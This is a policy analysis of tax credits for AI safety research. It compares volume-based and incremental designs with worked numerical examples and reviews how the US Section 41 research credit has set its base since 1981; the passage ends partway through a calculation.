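# Incremental and Volume-Based Tax Credits for AI Safety Research

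## Research tax credits and the proposal to aim one at AI safety

A research tax credit reduces a company's tax bill in return for spending on research and development. The United States has had one since 1981, and it is set out in Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, gives an official estimate that the credit will cost $188.9 billion in lost revenue over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. The subject of the research makes little difference to the claim, so a firm developing a better paint applies on the same terms as one developing a vaccine.

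Since 2025, a few American advocates and legal scholars have proposed a narrower tax credit that companies could claim only for research on making artificial intelligence safe. This covers research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities, and understanding what goes on inside them.

### What a credit is worth

A deduction lowers a company's taxable income, while a credit lowers the tax itself. The US federal corporate rate is 21 percent, so an extra $10 million deduction saves a profitable company $2.1 million, while a $10 million credit saves it $10 million. Rao and Simcoe explain in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* that a higher tax rate would make the deduction worth more, but not the credit.

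People sometimes confuse tax credits with deductions. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* describes the safety credit that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants, using a hypothetical developer with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying research. A 25 percent credit on that research would be worth $10 million, but Haykel treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which makes it a deduction. A bill written this way would save the developer only $2.1 million at a 21 percent tax rate, or about 5 cents per dollar of safety research instead of 25. Haykel offers the exemption as only one way the credit could work.

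Even a true credit is worth less than its face value under current US law. A company must subtract its Section 41 credit from the research costs it deducts, as the IRS describes in *Rev. Proc. 2025-28* (2025). For example, a $10 million credit reduces the company's deductions by $10 million, which raises its tax by $2.1 million and leaves a net gain of $7.9 million. Whether the same rule applied to a separate safety credit would depend on how Congress wrote it.

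For tax years beginning in 2022, 2023 and 2024, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research costs over five years. The 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, lets them deduct those costs at once. The Congressional Research Service dates this change to 2026 in one passage and to 2025 in another. The 2025 date is correct because the new Section 174A, which Counsel Stack publishes as *Domestic research or experimental expenditures*, applies to amounts that companies pay or incur in tax years beginning after December 31, 2024. Companies must still spread the deduction for foreign research costs over 15 years.

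Immediate deduction makes the income tax roughly neutral towards research. A company that spends $100 on research pays $79 after tax, and later keeps 79 cents of each dollar that the research earns. Because the tax takes the same share of cost and return, it has little effect on whether the research is worth funding. A credit on top of the deduction subsidizes research, at least for a company that owes tax. A company running at a loss has to carry the credit forward to a profitable year, unless the law lets it take cash instead.

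### Why governments subsidise private research

Research benefits people who did not pay for it. A company can patent a discovery or keep it secret, but rivals still copy it, and other people find uses for it that the company never considered. Economists call these benefits spillovers. Because the company weighs only its own return, it stops investing when more research would still benefit society.

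The Congressional Research Service reports that estimates typically put the social return on research at two to four times the private return, though one puts it at twenty times. The estimates vary widely partly because, as Rao and Simcoe concede, the value of spillovers is difficult to measure. But when rival firms race to make the same discovery first, society may devote too many resources to the race. The Congressional Research Service judges that the benefits outweigh this waste.

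A government could respond with grants, which leave officials to pick the projects, or with patents, which can slow the spread of the knowledge that justified intervening. A tax credit leaves the choice to companies, which often know more about the costs and prospects of their own projects. But companies choose projects for their private return, and a general credit makes all qualifying projects cheaper by about the same proportion, so companies tend to prefer the same projects as before. Anyone who thinks companies do the wrong mix of research, as well as too little, therefore has reason to want a targeted credit.

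Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, makes this argument for AI safety, citing the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as precedent. The act gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Arbel says the companies already had plenty of money and the credit changed where they spent the next dollar. Hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval over the following decades, but the act also gave manufacturers seven years of market exclusivity, so the number of approvals doesn't show how much the credit contributed.

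### Safety research and its spillovers

The spillover argument looks stronger for AI safety than for most research, because the company that pays may keep so little of the benefit. Some of it goes to competitors. In Arbel's example, a lab that publishes a breakthrough in reading a model's inner workings cannot stop other labs from using it. Much of the rest goes to the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of someone without their consent, the harm falls on a victim who may not be any company's customer.

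*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial labs may hold back from studying or publicising risks when the findings could hurt sales or invite regulation. A subsidy can offset only part of this reluctance. A company that fears what it might find may not do the research even if the government covers a quarter of the cost.

The kind of research also matters. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes marginal improvements to established training methods from exploratory work, such as attempts to build AI systems with formally provable safety guarantees. Exploratory work has large upfront costs and produces results that others can easily use, and Trout strongly suspects that the industry supplies too little of it. This is a plausible inference from general economics, but the estimates of two to four times the private return come from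 research at large, so they are not a sound basis for setting a credit rate for AI safety.

Much safety work pays for itself without a tax credit. Trout gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to present invented claims as fact. Unreliability keeps customers from using AI in high-stakes settings such as core banking, so a developer that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Developers have a similar incentive to fix most frequent, visible faults, but not to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing an event that may never happen wins few customers in the short term. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI. This pattern is what one would expect if underinvestment were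 concentrated in work on rare catastrophes, though expert opinion is weak evidence of underinvestment.

Research that companies published a few years ago points the same way. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) classifies 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 31 papers, concerned training with human feedback, which began as safety research but also made AI systems much more helpful to users. Another ten concerned robustness, meaning dependable behaviour on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which lets companies sell into higher-stakes settings. About half the papers were therefore in two areas with obvious commercial uses. The count leaves out unpublished work, and commercial value evidently does not explain all the research, since 19 papers dealt with interpretability,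 the study of models' inner workings, where the payoff is less direct.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies whether the market supplies enough of the safety work that customers want. In the paper's formal model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety. The businesses then bargain with it over fees, add safety training of their own, and compete for customers. Accidents cost the businesses money, and safety training makes accidents rarer.

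Competition generally drives the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier, however, bears the full cost of its own safety work but recovers only as much of the gain as it can bargain for in fees, so it may invest too little. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result concerns ordinary faults such as bad advice about a cancelled booking. Even for these faults, the company that builds the underlying model may underinvest, and a safety credit would mainly pay companies of that kind.

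The case for a subsidy is good where the work is exploratory and the risk is rare and severe, but much weaker where customers would have demanded the work anyway. These two kinds of work will be hard to tell apart on a tax return. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* acknowledges that there is no clear boundary even between safety research and research that makes AI more capable.

### Where the proposals stand

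As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted a tax credit specifically for AI safety research, though a minor provision may have gone unnoticed. The two main proposals are American. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) calls for a 25 percent credit for companies that raise their safety spending above the previous year's. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* proposes a safety research credit as part of a wider package of tax measures.

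ARI pressed Republicans in Congress to include its proposed credit in the 2025 tax law, Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The enacted law does not appear to include it. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) covers provisions as varied as tips and firearms transfers but mentions no AI safety credit. FYI lists a Senate bill from May 2025, the *American Innovation and Jobs Act of 2025* (2025), that would enhance the tax benefits for research in general.

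Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In November, 26 House members founded an AI safety caucus that promises bipartisan legislation, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). A tax credit for AI safety research would probably use many of the rules in Section 41.

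### Rates, windfalls and the base

Qualifying spending is the spending that counts towards a credit. Under Section 41, it consists of wages, supplies, computer rental and contract research costs for eligible research. A safety credit would need a narrower definition. Some credits also have a base, an amount of qualifying spending that earns no credit. Legislators try to set the base near what the company would have spent without the credit.

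Suppose a developer would spend $100 million on safety research without a credit. Congress offers a credit of 20 percent on spending above a base of $90 million, and the developer responds by spending $110 million. It receives 20 percent of $20 million, or $4 million. Its average rate, the total credit divided by total qualifying spending, is about 3.6 percent and determines what the Treasury pays. Its marginal rate, the credit it earns on one more dollar of spending, is 20 percent. If higher spending today also raised the base in later years, the marginal effective rate would be 20 percent minus the present value of the later credits lost per extra dollar spent. A manager deciding whether to hire one more safety researcher should look at the marginal rate.

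Congress set the base $10 million too low in this example, so $2 million of the credit is a windfall, paid for research that would have happened anyway. Additionality is the research that a credit causes, in this case $10 million. Dividing that by the $4 million in revenue the credit costs gives an additionality ratio of 2.5. A credit with a ratio below one may still be worthwhile. Rao and Simcoe point out that a government might reasonably pay more than a dollar for a dollar of extra research if the spillovers are large enough.

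If Congress dropped the base and paid 20 percent on all research spending, the developer would collect credit on the $100 million it would have spent anyway, and the credit would cost the Treasury several times as much. But Congress would no longer have to guess what the developer would have spent without the credit, and the developer would have no base to manipulate. Should a tax credit for AI safety research pay for all of a company's safety spending, or only for increases?

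## What each design pays for and what it costs

A volume-based credit pays for all of a company's qualifying spending, and an incremental credit pays only for the part above the base. Write c for the credit rate, S for the company's qualifying spending in a year, and B for the base:

Volume-based credit = c × S

Incremental credit = c × (S − B) when S is greater than B, and otherwise zero

If the base is fixed, a company spending above it earns c in extra credit for each additional dollar of research under either formula. Subtracting the base, B, therefore saves the Treasury c × B without changing the company's incentive to spend more.

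Suppose a lab would spend $100 million a year on safety research without a credit. Congress offers a 10 percent credit, and the lab responds by doing 10 percent more research, so it spends $110 million. Economists would say the lab's user-cost elasticity is one, meaning that its research spending rises by one percent for each one percent fall in after-tax cost. This example ignores the rule that companies must subtract the credit from their deductions, and it assumes that the lab owes enough tax to use the credit.

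| Design (10 percent rate) | Lab spends | Credit paid | Windfall | Extra research | Additionality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume-based | $110m | $11m | $10m | $10m | 0.91 |
| Incremental, base of $100m | $110m | $1m | $0 | $10m | 10 |
| Incremental, base of $50m | $110m | $6m | $5m | $10m | 1.67 |
| Incremental, base of $120m | $100m | $0 | $0 | $0 | None |

A base of $100 million is ideal here because it equals what the lab would have spent anyway. The incremental credit then funds the same research as the volume-based credit at one eleventh of the cost. With a base of $120 million, the lab would have to add more than $20 million of research before it earned any credit, so the credit would cost nothing and have no effect.

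Capping a volume-based credit reduces its cost, but *Tax Policy* (2009), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that a cap can also remove the incentive for companies that spend more than the limit. If Congress paid the 10 percent only on the first $80 million of spending, the lab would collect $8 million. Its next dollar of research would earn no credit, so it would stay at $100 million and the whole $8 million would be a windfall. Companies that spend less than the limit would still have an incentive to do more research.

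With a perfect base, the additionality ratio is always one divided by the credit rate, however little the company responds, so the ratio of 10 in the table is not evidence of a large response. A lab that added only $1 million of research would receive $100,000, and the ratio would still be 10. Under a volume-based credit, the ratio depends heavily on the response, and Rao and Simcoe note that it is always lower than the user-cost elasticity.

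Legislators can still rank the designs without knowing how strongly labs would respond. GAO reasons that if two credits give the same reward for extra research, the cheaper one must produce more research per dollar of lost revenue. If the lab added $5 million instead of $10 million, that ratio would fall to about 0.48 for the volume-based credit and 0.91 for the credit with a $50 million base, but the ranking would not change.

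### Spending the savings on a higher rate

Congress could also keep the budget at $11 million and use the savings to raise the rate. If the lab's response stays proportional to the rate, a rate of c produces $100 million × c of extra research. With a perfect base, the credit then costs $100 million × c², so $11 million would fund a rate of about 33 percent and produce about $33 million of extra research, compared with $10 million from the volume-based credit. Even with the poor base of $50 million, the same budget would fund a rate of about 16.5 percent and produce about $16.5 million of extra research.

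*Tax Policy for Innovation* (Hall, 2022) recommends an incremental credit at a much higher rate if the goal is a large increase in research. The case for such a credit gets stronger as the justified rate rises. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the best credit rate for research in general would be 14 percent if social returns are twice private returns, and 21 percent if they are four times private returns. In the example, a 21 percent volume-based credit would cost $25.4 million, including a $21 million windfall, while an incremental credit with a perfect base would cost $4.4 million.

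The $33 million figure is probably too optimistic. A lab that wants a third more safety research needs more researchers, and Hall points out that the supply of scientists and engineers grows slowly. Some of the money would therefore go to higher pay for existing researchers. This would also happen under a volume-based credit, but to a lesser extent, because the incremental credit increases demand more.

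### Why a real base misses

Nobody can observe the perfect base, which is what the lab would have spent without the credit. Once the credit exists, the lab's tax return shows spending of $110 million. The lab might otherwise have spent $100 million, the same $110 million, or only $80 million. Asking the lab would not settle the question, because it would gain $100,000 a year for each $1 million by which it understated the base.

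Officials therefore have to use a proxy, such as past spending. This can work tolerably for a mature company, whose research budget tends to change slowly. It is likely to work less well for AI safety, because a fast-growing lab may expand its safety team with or without a credit. Last year's spending would then be a poor guide to what the lab would have spent this year without the credit.

A base that is too low creates a windfall but keeps the incentive to do more research. In GAO's example, a company would spend $10 million on research anyway and can earn a credit of 13 percent after the loss of deductions. Its windfall is $130,000 with a base of $9 million and $1.17 million with a base of $1 million. In both cases, the company earns another $130,000 if it does another $1 million of research. A volume-based credit is the extreme case because it is an incremental credit with a base of zero.

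A base that is too high is more dangerous, because it can remove the incentive. If the company in GAO's example had a base of $10.6 million, another $1 million of research would earn it a credit of only $52,000. If the base were above $11 million, the company would earn no credit.

The safety lab example shows how suddenly the incentive can disappear. The lab would not fund the extra $10 million of projects without help, because they are worth slightly less to it than they cost. Suppose, for illustration, that their value falls steadily from 100 cents per dollar spent on the best project to 90 cents on the worst. The lab then loses $500,000 on the whole batch before counting the credit. If the base were set 4 percent too high, at $104 million, the lab would receive $600,000 and go ahead, and the Treasury would save money, but if it were set 6 percent too high, at $106 million, the lab would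 receive only $400,000 and do none of the extra research. A legislature that is unsure where to set the base should therefore aim low.

Even a base that starts out accurate can become too high when companies cut research in a downturn. Köhler, Larédo and Rammer (2012), in *The Impact and Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, conclude that incremental credits do little in such conditions, citing Japan's experience.

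A rolling base is calculated from a lab's own spending in recent years, so research today raises the base later. Suppose the credit rate is 10 percent and the base is the lab's average spending over the previous three years. An extra $1 million this year earns $100,000 now, but it also raises the base by $333,333 in each of the next three years, which costs the lab $33,333 of credit each time. The lab eventually loses the full $100,000 and gains only the use of the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the lost credits are worth about $90,800 today, so the marginal effective rate is about 0.9 percent rather than the statutory 10 percent.

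The incentive can even be negative. If the lab is below its base this year but expects to be above it in the next three, an extra $1 million of spending earns no credit now and reduces later credits by raising the base, so the lab would do better to postpone the research.

A fixed base avoids this because it is tied to a past period, which the company can't change. But it gets less accurate as the company grows, shrinks or changes its business. If Congress updates it regularly, companies will expect the updates and treat it as a rolling base. Hall reports that several countries, including the United States and France, abandoned or greatly modified their incremental credits.

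### The case for paying on everything

A volume-based credit needs no base, so none of these errors can occur. A manager who knows the rate and the research budget can calculate the credit. Rao and Simcoe describe such credits as easier for companies to understand, easier for governments to administer, and more predictable for companies with steady research spending.

An incremental credit is much less predictable than a volume-based one. If the lab's spending rose from $110 million to $120 million, its volume-based credit would rise from $11 million to $12 million. An incremental credit with a base of $100 million would double, from $1 million to $2 million, and a modest budget cut could reduce it to zero. Köhler and colleagues report that these swings made it hard for companies to plan, and that smaller companies found the incremental approach too complex. Most countries have gradually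 moved towards volume-based credits.

An incremental credit with a rolling base also gives little to a lab that raises its spending once and then holds it steady. Suppose the lab raises its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million and keeps it there. A 10% volume-based credit pays $11 million every year. A 10% incremental credit with a three-year rolling base pays $1 million in the first year, about $670,000 in the second, $330,000 in the third, and nothing after that, although the lab is still doing $10 million more research a year than it otherwise would. The credit shrinks because the higher spending gradually raises the base. With a fixed base of $100 million, the credit would remain $1 million a year.

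A volume-based credit is simpler to claim than an incremental one, because the company and the tax authority need to agree only on this year's spending, not on spending in the base years. But they still have to agree on what counts as research, which is expensive. In a Canadian survey that Köhler and colleagues cite, companies claiming Canada's volume-based credit reported compliance costs of 5.5 percent of the credit on claims above C$500,000, and up to 15 percent on claims below C$100,000.

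The incremental credit may be better at limiting fraud. Köhler and colleagues describe how France and Germany prepared for research credits together in the early 1980s, expecting 30 percent of companies to overstate their research at first. The German minister found this intolerable. The French minister replied that companies could not keep overstating for long if the credit depended on increases in research spending.

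The safety lab illustrates the French argument. If the lab passes off $5 million of ordinary engineering as safety research each year, a volume-based credit pays it an extra $500,000 every year. If the base is last year's spending, the lab collects the $500,000 only once, because the mislabeled $5 million then becomes part of its base. To gain again, it has to mislabel an additional $5 million. A fixed base doesn't provide this protection, but the moving base that does also weakens the incentive to do real research.

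Volume-based credits are criticized mainly for their windfall, $10 million of the $11 million credit in the example, but they should be compared with an incremental credit that a legislature could actually write. The Congressional Research Service judges that the current US credit, with all its rules about bases, targets extra research no better than a flat credit of about 8.2 percent on all qualifying spending, which would cost roughly the same. Simplicity is a good argument for a volume-based credit if the alternative has a badly designed base, but a weak one if the base is only somewhat too low. Even the $50 million base in the example, which is half the correct level, saves $5 million.

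### When a ratio below one is good value

The volume-based credit in the example costs $11 million and produces $10 million of research. That can still be good value if the spillovers are large enough.

Rao and Simcoe imagine a project that costs $10 and would bring $4 of benefits to the company and $20 to society. The company will not fund it alone. A $6 credit cuts the company's cost to $4, which makes the project just worth doing, and society gains $20 of benefits for $10 of resources. The government has paid $6 to draw out $4 of the company's own money, a ratio of about 0.67. But the additionality ratio as usually defined counts all $10 of extra research, which makes it 1.67. The example shows that a subsidy can sensibly exceed what the company puts in, but an additionality ratio below one also requires windfalls.

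Windfalls cost the Treasury a lot of money, but they transfer it from taxpayers to the lab's owners rather than using up resources as research does. Society loses mainly because the taxes that fund them discourage some work and investment. Suppose raising a dollar of tax does 30 cents of such damage, and each dollar of extra safety research brings $2 of benefits, as in Rao and Simcoe's example. The volume-based credit then produces $20 million of benefits from $10 million of research and does $3.3 million of damage through taxes, for a net gain of $6.7 million. The credit with a perfect base has a net gain of $9.7 million, which is only $3 million more, although it costs the Treasury $10 million less.

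This calculation may understate the cost of windfalls, because it counts a dollar to a lab's shareholders as worth as much as a dollar to anyone else, and many legislators would disagree. Legislators might also prefer to spend the $10 million on grants to independent safety researchers, which could produce other benefits. The calculation leaves out the cost of claiming and auditing the credit.

Evidence from a real volume-based scheme is less encouraging. Köhler and colleagues report that Lokshin and Mohnen's evaluation of the Dutch research incentive found welfare losses of up to 85 percent of the forgone revenue, even after allowing for large benefits to society. Köhler and colleagues knew of no other study that had attempted such a full accounting, so it is unclear how far the result applies elsewhere.

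If raising each dollar of tax does 30 cents of damage to the economy, the volume-based credit in the example breaks even when each extra dollar of research is worth about $1.33 to society. An incremental credit with a perfect base breaks even at $1.03. Exploratory work on rare catastrophes might easily be worth more than $1.33 per dollar, while work on making a chatbot more reliable for paying customers might be worth somewhere between the two figures.

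## How the US Section 41 credit sets its base

Congress has given the US research credit three main bases, in 1981, 1989 and 2006. The first rose with a company's own spending, which cancelled most of the incentive to do more research. The second relies on figures from the 1980s, which are now out of date. The third again rises with a company's recent spending, but at half the rate. Companies now choose between the second and the third, and nearly all of them get something close to a volume-based credit, although Section 41 is still titled "Credit for increasing research activities".

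The rates that follow leave out the loss of deductions that comes with the credit, until the comparison with Treasury's figures, which include it.

### The rolling base of 1981

The original credit paid 25 percent of a company's qualified research expenses (QREs) above its base. According to the Congressional Research Service, the original base was the company's average QREs over the previous three years or half of its QREs in the current year, whichever was greater. The U.S. Code generally counts only 65 percent of what a company pays outside researchers as QREs.

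Rao and Simcoe point out that this rule created three zones. A company that spent less than its three-year average earned no credit on an extra dollar of research. A company that spent between one and two times its average earned the full 25 cents. Above twice the average, each extra dollar also raised the base by 50 cents, so the company earned only 12.5 cents.

Those were the rewards in the year of the spending. Because the base was a rolling one, a company that stayed in the middle zone lost a third of its 25 cents in each of the next three years. At an interest rate of r, its marginal effective rate was:

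25% × [1 − (1/3) × (1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + 1/(1+r)³)]

At 5 percent interest, the three fractions add up to about 2.72. A third of that is 0.908, so the company kept 0.092 of the statutory rate, which is about 2.3 percent of the added spending. A manager considering a $1 million project could therefore expect a net benefit of about $23,000.

The rate was negative for a company that fell below its three-year average in a bad year and then returned to the middle zone. An extra $1 million of research in the bad year cost it about $227,000 in later credits, in present value. The rate was also negative for a company that more than doubled its research in one year and then grew slowly. An extra $1 million in the year of the jump earned it $125,000 at first and cost it about $227,000 later.

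Companies with very fast, sustained growth did much better. If research spending grew by more than about 45 percent every year, half of current spending always exceeded the average of the previous three years, so past spending never entered the base. The company earned 12.5 cents on each extra dollar without reducing its later credits.

These calculations are illustrative, but tax returns suggest that weak and negative incentives were common. The U.S. Treasury's October 2016 paper *Research and Experimentation (R&E) Credit* cites a study by Altshuler that used confidential returns from 1981 to 1984. Altshuler found that the effective rate was much lower than 25 percent, and perhaps zero or negative. Treasury concludes that the original base gave many companies no incentive or a negative one.

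The damage depended partly on whether managers looked ahead. A manager who considered only the current year's tax form would have seen a 25 percent credit and might have responded to it. Treasury says it is unclear how well managers know their company's effective rate when they decide on research. But a base that works only when managers misunderstand it is a poor model for a new credit, particularly when the claimants would be a few large companies with expert tax departments.

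In 1986 Congress kept the rolling base but cut the statutory rate to 20 percent, which lowered the marginal effective rate in the middle zone to about 1.8 percent.

### The 1989 base and its minimum

Congress replaced the rolling base in 1989, after critics complained that extra research raised later bases. The new base is still in force for what is now called the regular credit, which pays 20 percent. A company multiplies two numbers:

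Base = fixed-base percentage × average gross receipts over the previous four years

Gross receipts are roughly the company's sales. The fixed-base percentage is the company's total QREs from 1984 to 1988 divided by its total gross receipts in the same years, up to a maximum of 16 percent. PolicyRisk's *§41 Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, a copy of the current official code, contains these rules and the 20 percent rate. Younger companies start with a fixed-base percentage of 3 percent.

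The formula assumes that a company would normally keep spending the same share of its sales on research as it did in the 1980s. The base grows with the company's sales but not with its research spending, so the marginal effective rate is the full 20 percent.

In an example based on one from Treasury, a company has $100 million of QREs, average gross receipts of $1 billion and a fixed-base percentage of 6 percent. Its base is 6 percent of $1 billion, or $60 million, and its credit is 20 percent of the remaining $40 million of QREs, or $8 million. If it raises its QREs to $110 million, the credit rises to $10 million. The company earns a 20 percent credit on the extra research, while the government pays 8 to 9 percent of the company's total QREs.

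The law also sets a minimum, however. The base can never be less than half of the company's QREs in the current year. In a second Treasury example, the fixed-base percentage is 4 percent, so the formula gives a base of $40 million, and the minimum raises it to $50 million. The credit is then $10 million. If the company spends another $10 million, its base rises by $5 million and its credit by only $1 million. Writing Q for current QREs, the credit at the minimum is:

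20% × (Q − Q/2) = 10% × Q

This is a volume-based credit of 10 percent. The company's history no longer affects the calculation, and the average and marginal credit rates are both 10 percent.

The minimum limits the windfall for companies with very low bases, but it greatly weakens their incentive to do more research. Without it, the company in the second example would have a base of $40 million and a credit of $12 million, and it would earn 20 percent on any extra research. The minimum saves the Treasury $2 million, one sixth of the cost, and halves the incentive. The incentive falls by half whenever the minimum applies, while the saving is larger for companies with lower bases and reaches half of the cost only when the base is zero.

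The minimum base applies when a company's qualified research expenses (QREs), as a share of its average gross receipts, are more than twice its fixed-base percentage. Because that percentage cannot exceed 16 percent, the minimum applies to any company with QREs above 32 percent of its average receipts, regardless of its history. Many AI developers probably exceed 32 percent under the general research credit, because they spent heavily on research before they had much to sell and their four-year average receipts lag behind their current sales.

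The Congressional Research Service estimates that the minimum base applies to 98 percent of corporations using the regular credit. It derived this figure from total dollar amounts on tax forms, not from a count of companies, so the true number could be somewhat different. Treasury's figures for 2013 are close, with companies at the minimum accounting for about nine tenths of the research spending under the regular credit.

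For some companies, the fixed base is too high. If the fixed-base percentage in Treasury's example were 12 percent, the base would be $120 million, and the credit would give a company planning to spend $100 million no incentive to spend a little more. This can happen when a company's sales have grown much faster than its research spending since the 1980s, or when it has moved into a business that needs less research.

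A company that existed in the 1980s has to document its research from those years, and the law requires it to measure that research consistently with its current claim. If it has bought another business, it may also need that business's records, and if it has sold a division, it may need to separate out the division's spending. Treasury describes obtaining and keeping this information as burdensome and often impossible.

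To help some of these companies, Congress added another option in 1996, the alternative incremental research credit, and repealed it in 2008. It paid a small credit on research spending above a set share of gross receipts. Rao and Simcoe report that it mainly benefited companies whose research had fallen as a share of sales since the 1980s.

### The return to a rolling base in 2006

In 2006 Congress added the alternative simplified credit (ASC), which applies to a company's qualified research expenses (QREs) above a base. The base is half of the company's average QREs over the previous three years. Congress initially set the rate at 12 percent, then raised it to 14 percent in a 2008 law. A company with no QREs in any one of those three years instead receives a credit of 6 percent of its current QREs.

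Treasury's account of the design explains the return to a rolling base. Recent spending is arguably a better guide to what a company would spend without the credit than a ratio from the 1980s. The company is also more likely to have records of recent spending, and it no longer has to measure its gross receipts, which removes one source of disputes with the IRS. Halving the average addresses the main weakness of the 1981 base by making the base much easier to exceed.

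It also halves the later penalty. If a company spends an extra $1 million, it earns $140,000 now. Its three-year average rises by $333,333 in each of the next three years, but its base rises by only half of that, $166,667, so it loses $23,333 of credit each time. The company eventually gives back $70,000 and keeps the other $70,000. Allowing for interest, its marginal effective rate is:

14% × [1 − (1/6) × (1/(1+r) + 1/(1+r)² + 1/(1+r)³)]

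At 5 percent interest, the 14 percent credit has a marginal effective rate of about 7.6 percent. If the base were not halved, the rate would be only 1.3 percent.

The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment Under Current Law* uses the same formula and reports a result of 8.1 percent at an interest rate of 6.82 percent, but the formula gives 7.9 percent at that rate. It gives 8.1 percent at an interest rate of about 9 percent, the rate mentioned in a footnote in the agency's February 2026 report.

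Negative rates are still possible under the ASC, but much less likely. A company falls below the base only if it cuts its research spending to less than half of its recent average. An extra dollar of research would then earn no credit and, if spending recovered the following year, would reduce later credits by about 6 cents.

This safer base creates a large windfall. A company whose research spending never changes has a base of half that spending, so it collects 14 percent of the other half, an average rate of 7 percent. The 1981 credit would have paid it nothing. The ASC costs 7 cents per dollar of research to create an incentive of 7.6 cents, so it is barely more targeted than a volume-based credit.

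Even this small advantage can disappear for a growing company. Growth shrinks past spending relative to current spending, and the formula is the same one that discounts a future credit loss at the interest rate. If a company's research spending grows steadily at the interest rate, its average and marginal effective rates under the ASC are therefore equal. If spending grows faster, the government pays a higher average rate than the marginal rate that encourages additional research.

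The table compares the bases for an illustrative company whose research grows by 5 percent a year, with interest also at 5 percent.

| Base | Statutory rate | Marginal effective rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981: three-year average | 25% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1989: fixed base equal to 60% of current QREs | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| 1989: minimum base | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 2006: half of three-year average | 14% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

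Only the fixed base above the minimum gives the company a much higher marginal rate than the government pays on average.

The problem is worse for a company growing as fast as some AI developers. Suppose a lab spends $25 million, $50 million and $100 million on qualifying research in three successive years, then $200 million in the fourth. Half of its average over the first three years is about $29 million, so its credit in the fourth year is about $23.9 million, an average rate of 12 percent. Its marginal effective rate is still 7.6 percent. A volume-based credit of 7.6 percent would create the same incentive and cost about $15.3 million.

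In its 2009 study, GAO advised Congress to consider dropping the regular credit and adding a minimum base to the ASC. If the minimum were half of current QREs, as it is under the regular credit, the lab's credit in the fourth year would fall to $14 million. While the lab kept growing, its marginal effective rate would be 7 percent, only slightly lower than before, because its spending would no longer raise its base in later years. A minimum base works well here because it replaces a rolling base far below the lab's current spending, whereas under the regular credit it replaces a fixed base that was giving the company a full 20 percent incentive.

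### How much of the credit is still incremental

Treasury's breakdown for 2013 shows how much research falls under each method:

| Method | Share of corporate returns | Share of QREs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular credit, base above the minimum | 5% | 3% |
| Regular credit, minimum base | 44% | 28% |
| ASC | 51% | 69% |

The shares differ a little by the value of the credits. The Congressional Research Service reports that corporations claimed $7.8 billion under the ASC in 2014, 73 percent more than under the regular credit. These figures are old, but the agency sees no reason to think general use of the credit has changed.

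The ASC is popular even though most companies using the regular credit get 10 percent of their QREs, while a company with steady research spending gets 7 percent under the ASC. Treasury takes the difference as a sign that the regular credit is costly to claim. Some companies also choose the ASC because their fixed base is so high that the regular credit would pay them little or nothing. Their choice helps explain why so few of the companies that use the regular credit have a base above the minimum. If everyone had to use the regular credit, more companies would have a base above the minimum, and more would get no credit.

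The Congressional Research Service calculates an "effective average" credit rate of 8.2 percent. This is an average of marginal effective rates, weighted by research spending, so it describes the typical incentive for an extra dollar of research. The agency uses 10 percent for the regular credit and 8.1 percent for the ASC, then adjusts for contract research that doesn't count toward the credit. Using 7.9 percent for the ASC would lower the result by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

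The agency concluded that the credit targets extra research no better than a flat credit, and Treasury had reached nearly the same conclusion a decade earlier. Treasury found that the credit works exactly or almost exactly like a flat-rate credit for most research spending, and that the marginal rate was well above the average rate for only 3 percent of corporate research.

This is strong evidence about the bases that Congress wrote, mostly because it follows from arithmetic, but weaker evidence against incremental credits in general. The regular credit worked as an incremental credit should for companies whose base was above the minimum. In 2013, their marginal rate was 13 percent after the loss of deductions, and their average rate was 5.6 percent. Other companies lost this advantage because of the minimum base and the rolling base set at half of average recent spending. Congress could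 have designed both differently, but the alternatives were a rolling base that destroyed the incentive and a fixed base that became less relevant every year.

### Why published rates for the same credit differ

Rao and Simcoe use Treasury's 2013 figures for the marginal effective rate, which are 6.5 percent for companies at the minimum base and 5.0 percent for those using the ASC. These look much lower than the Congressional Research Service's 8.2 percent, mainly because Treasury subtracts the tax cost of lost deductions.

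The current rule, in PolicyRisk's *§280C Certain Expenses for Which Credits Are Allowable*, lets a company reduce its credit by the corporate tax rate instead of reducing its deduction. The two choices have about the same value for a corporation that deducts its research costs immediately. Treasury reports that more than 90 percent of corporations chose the smaller credit.

In 2013 the top corporate rate was 35 percent, so a company kept 65 percent of its credit. The rate is now 21 percent, and it keeps 79 percent. At 5 percent interest, the marginal effective rates are:

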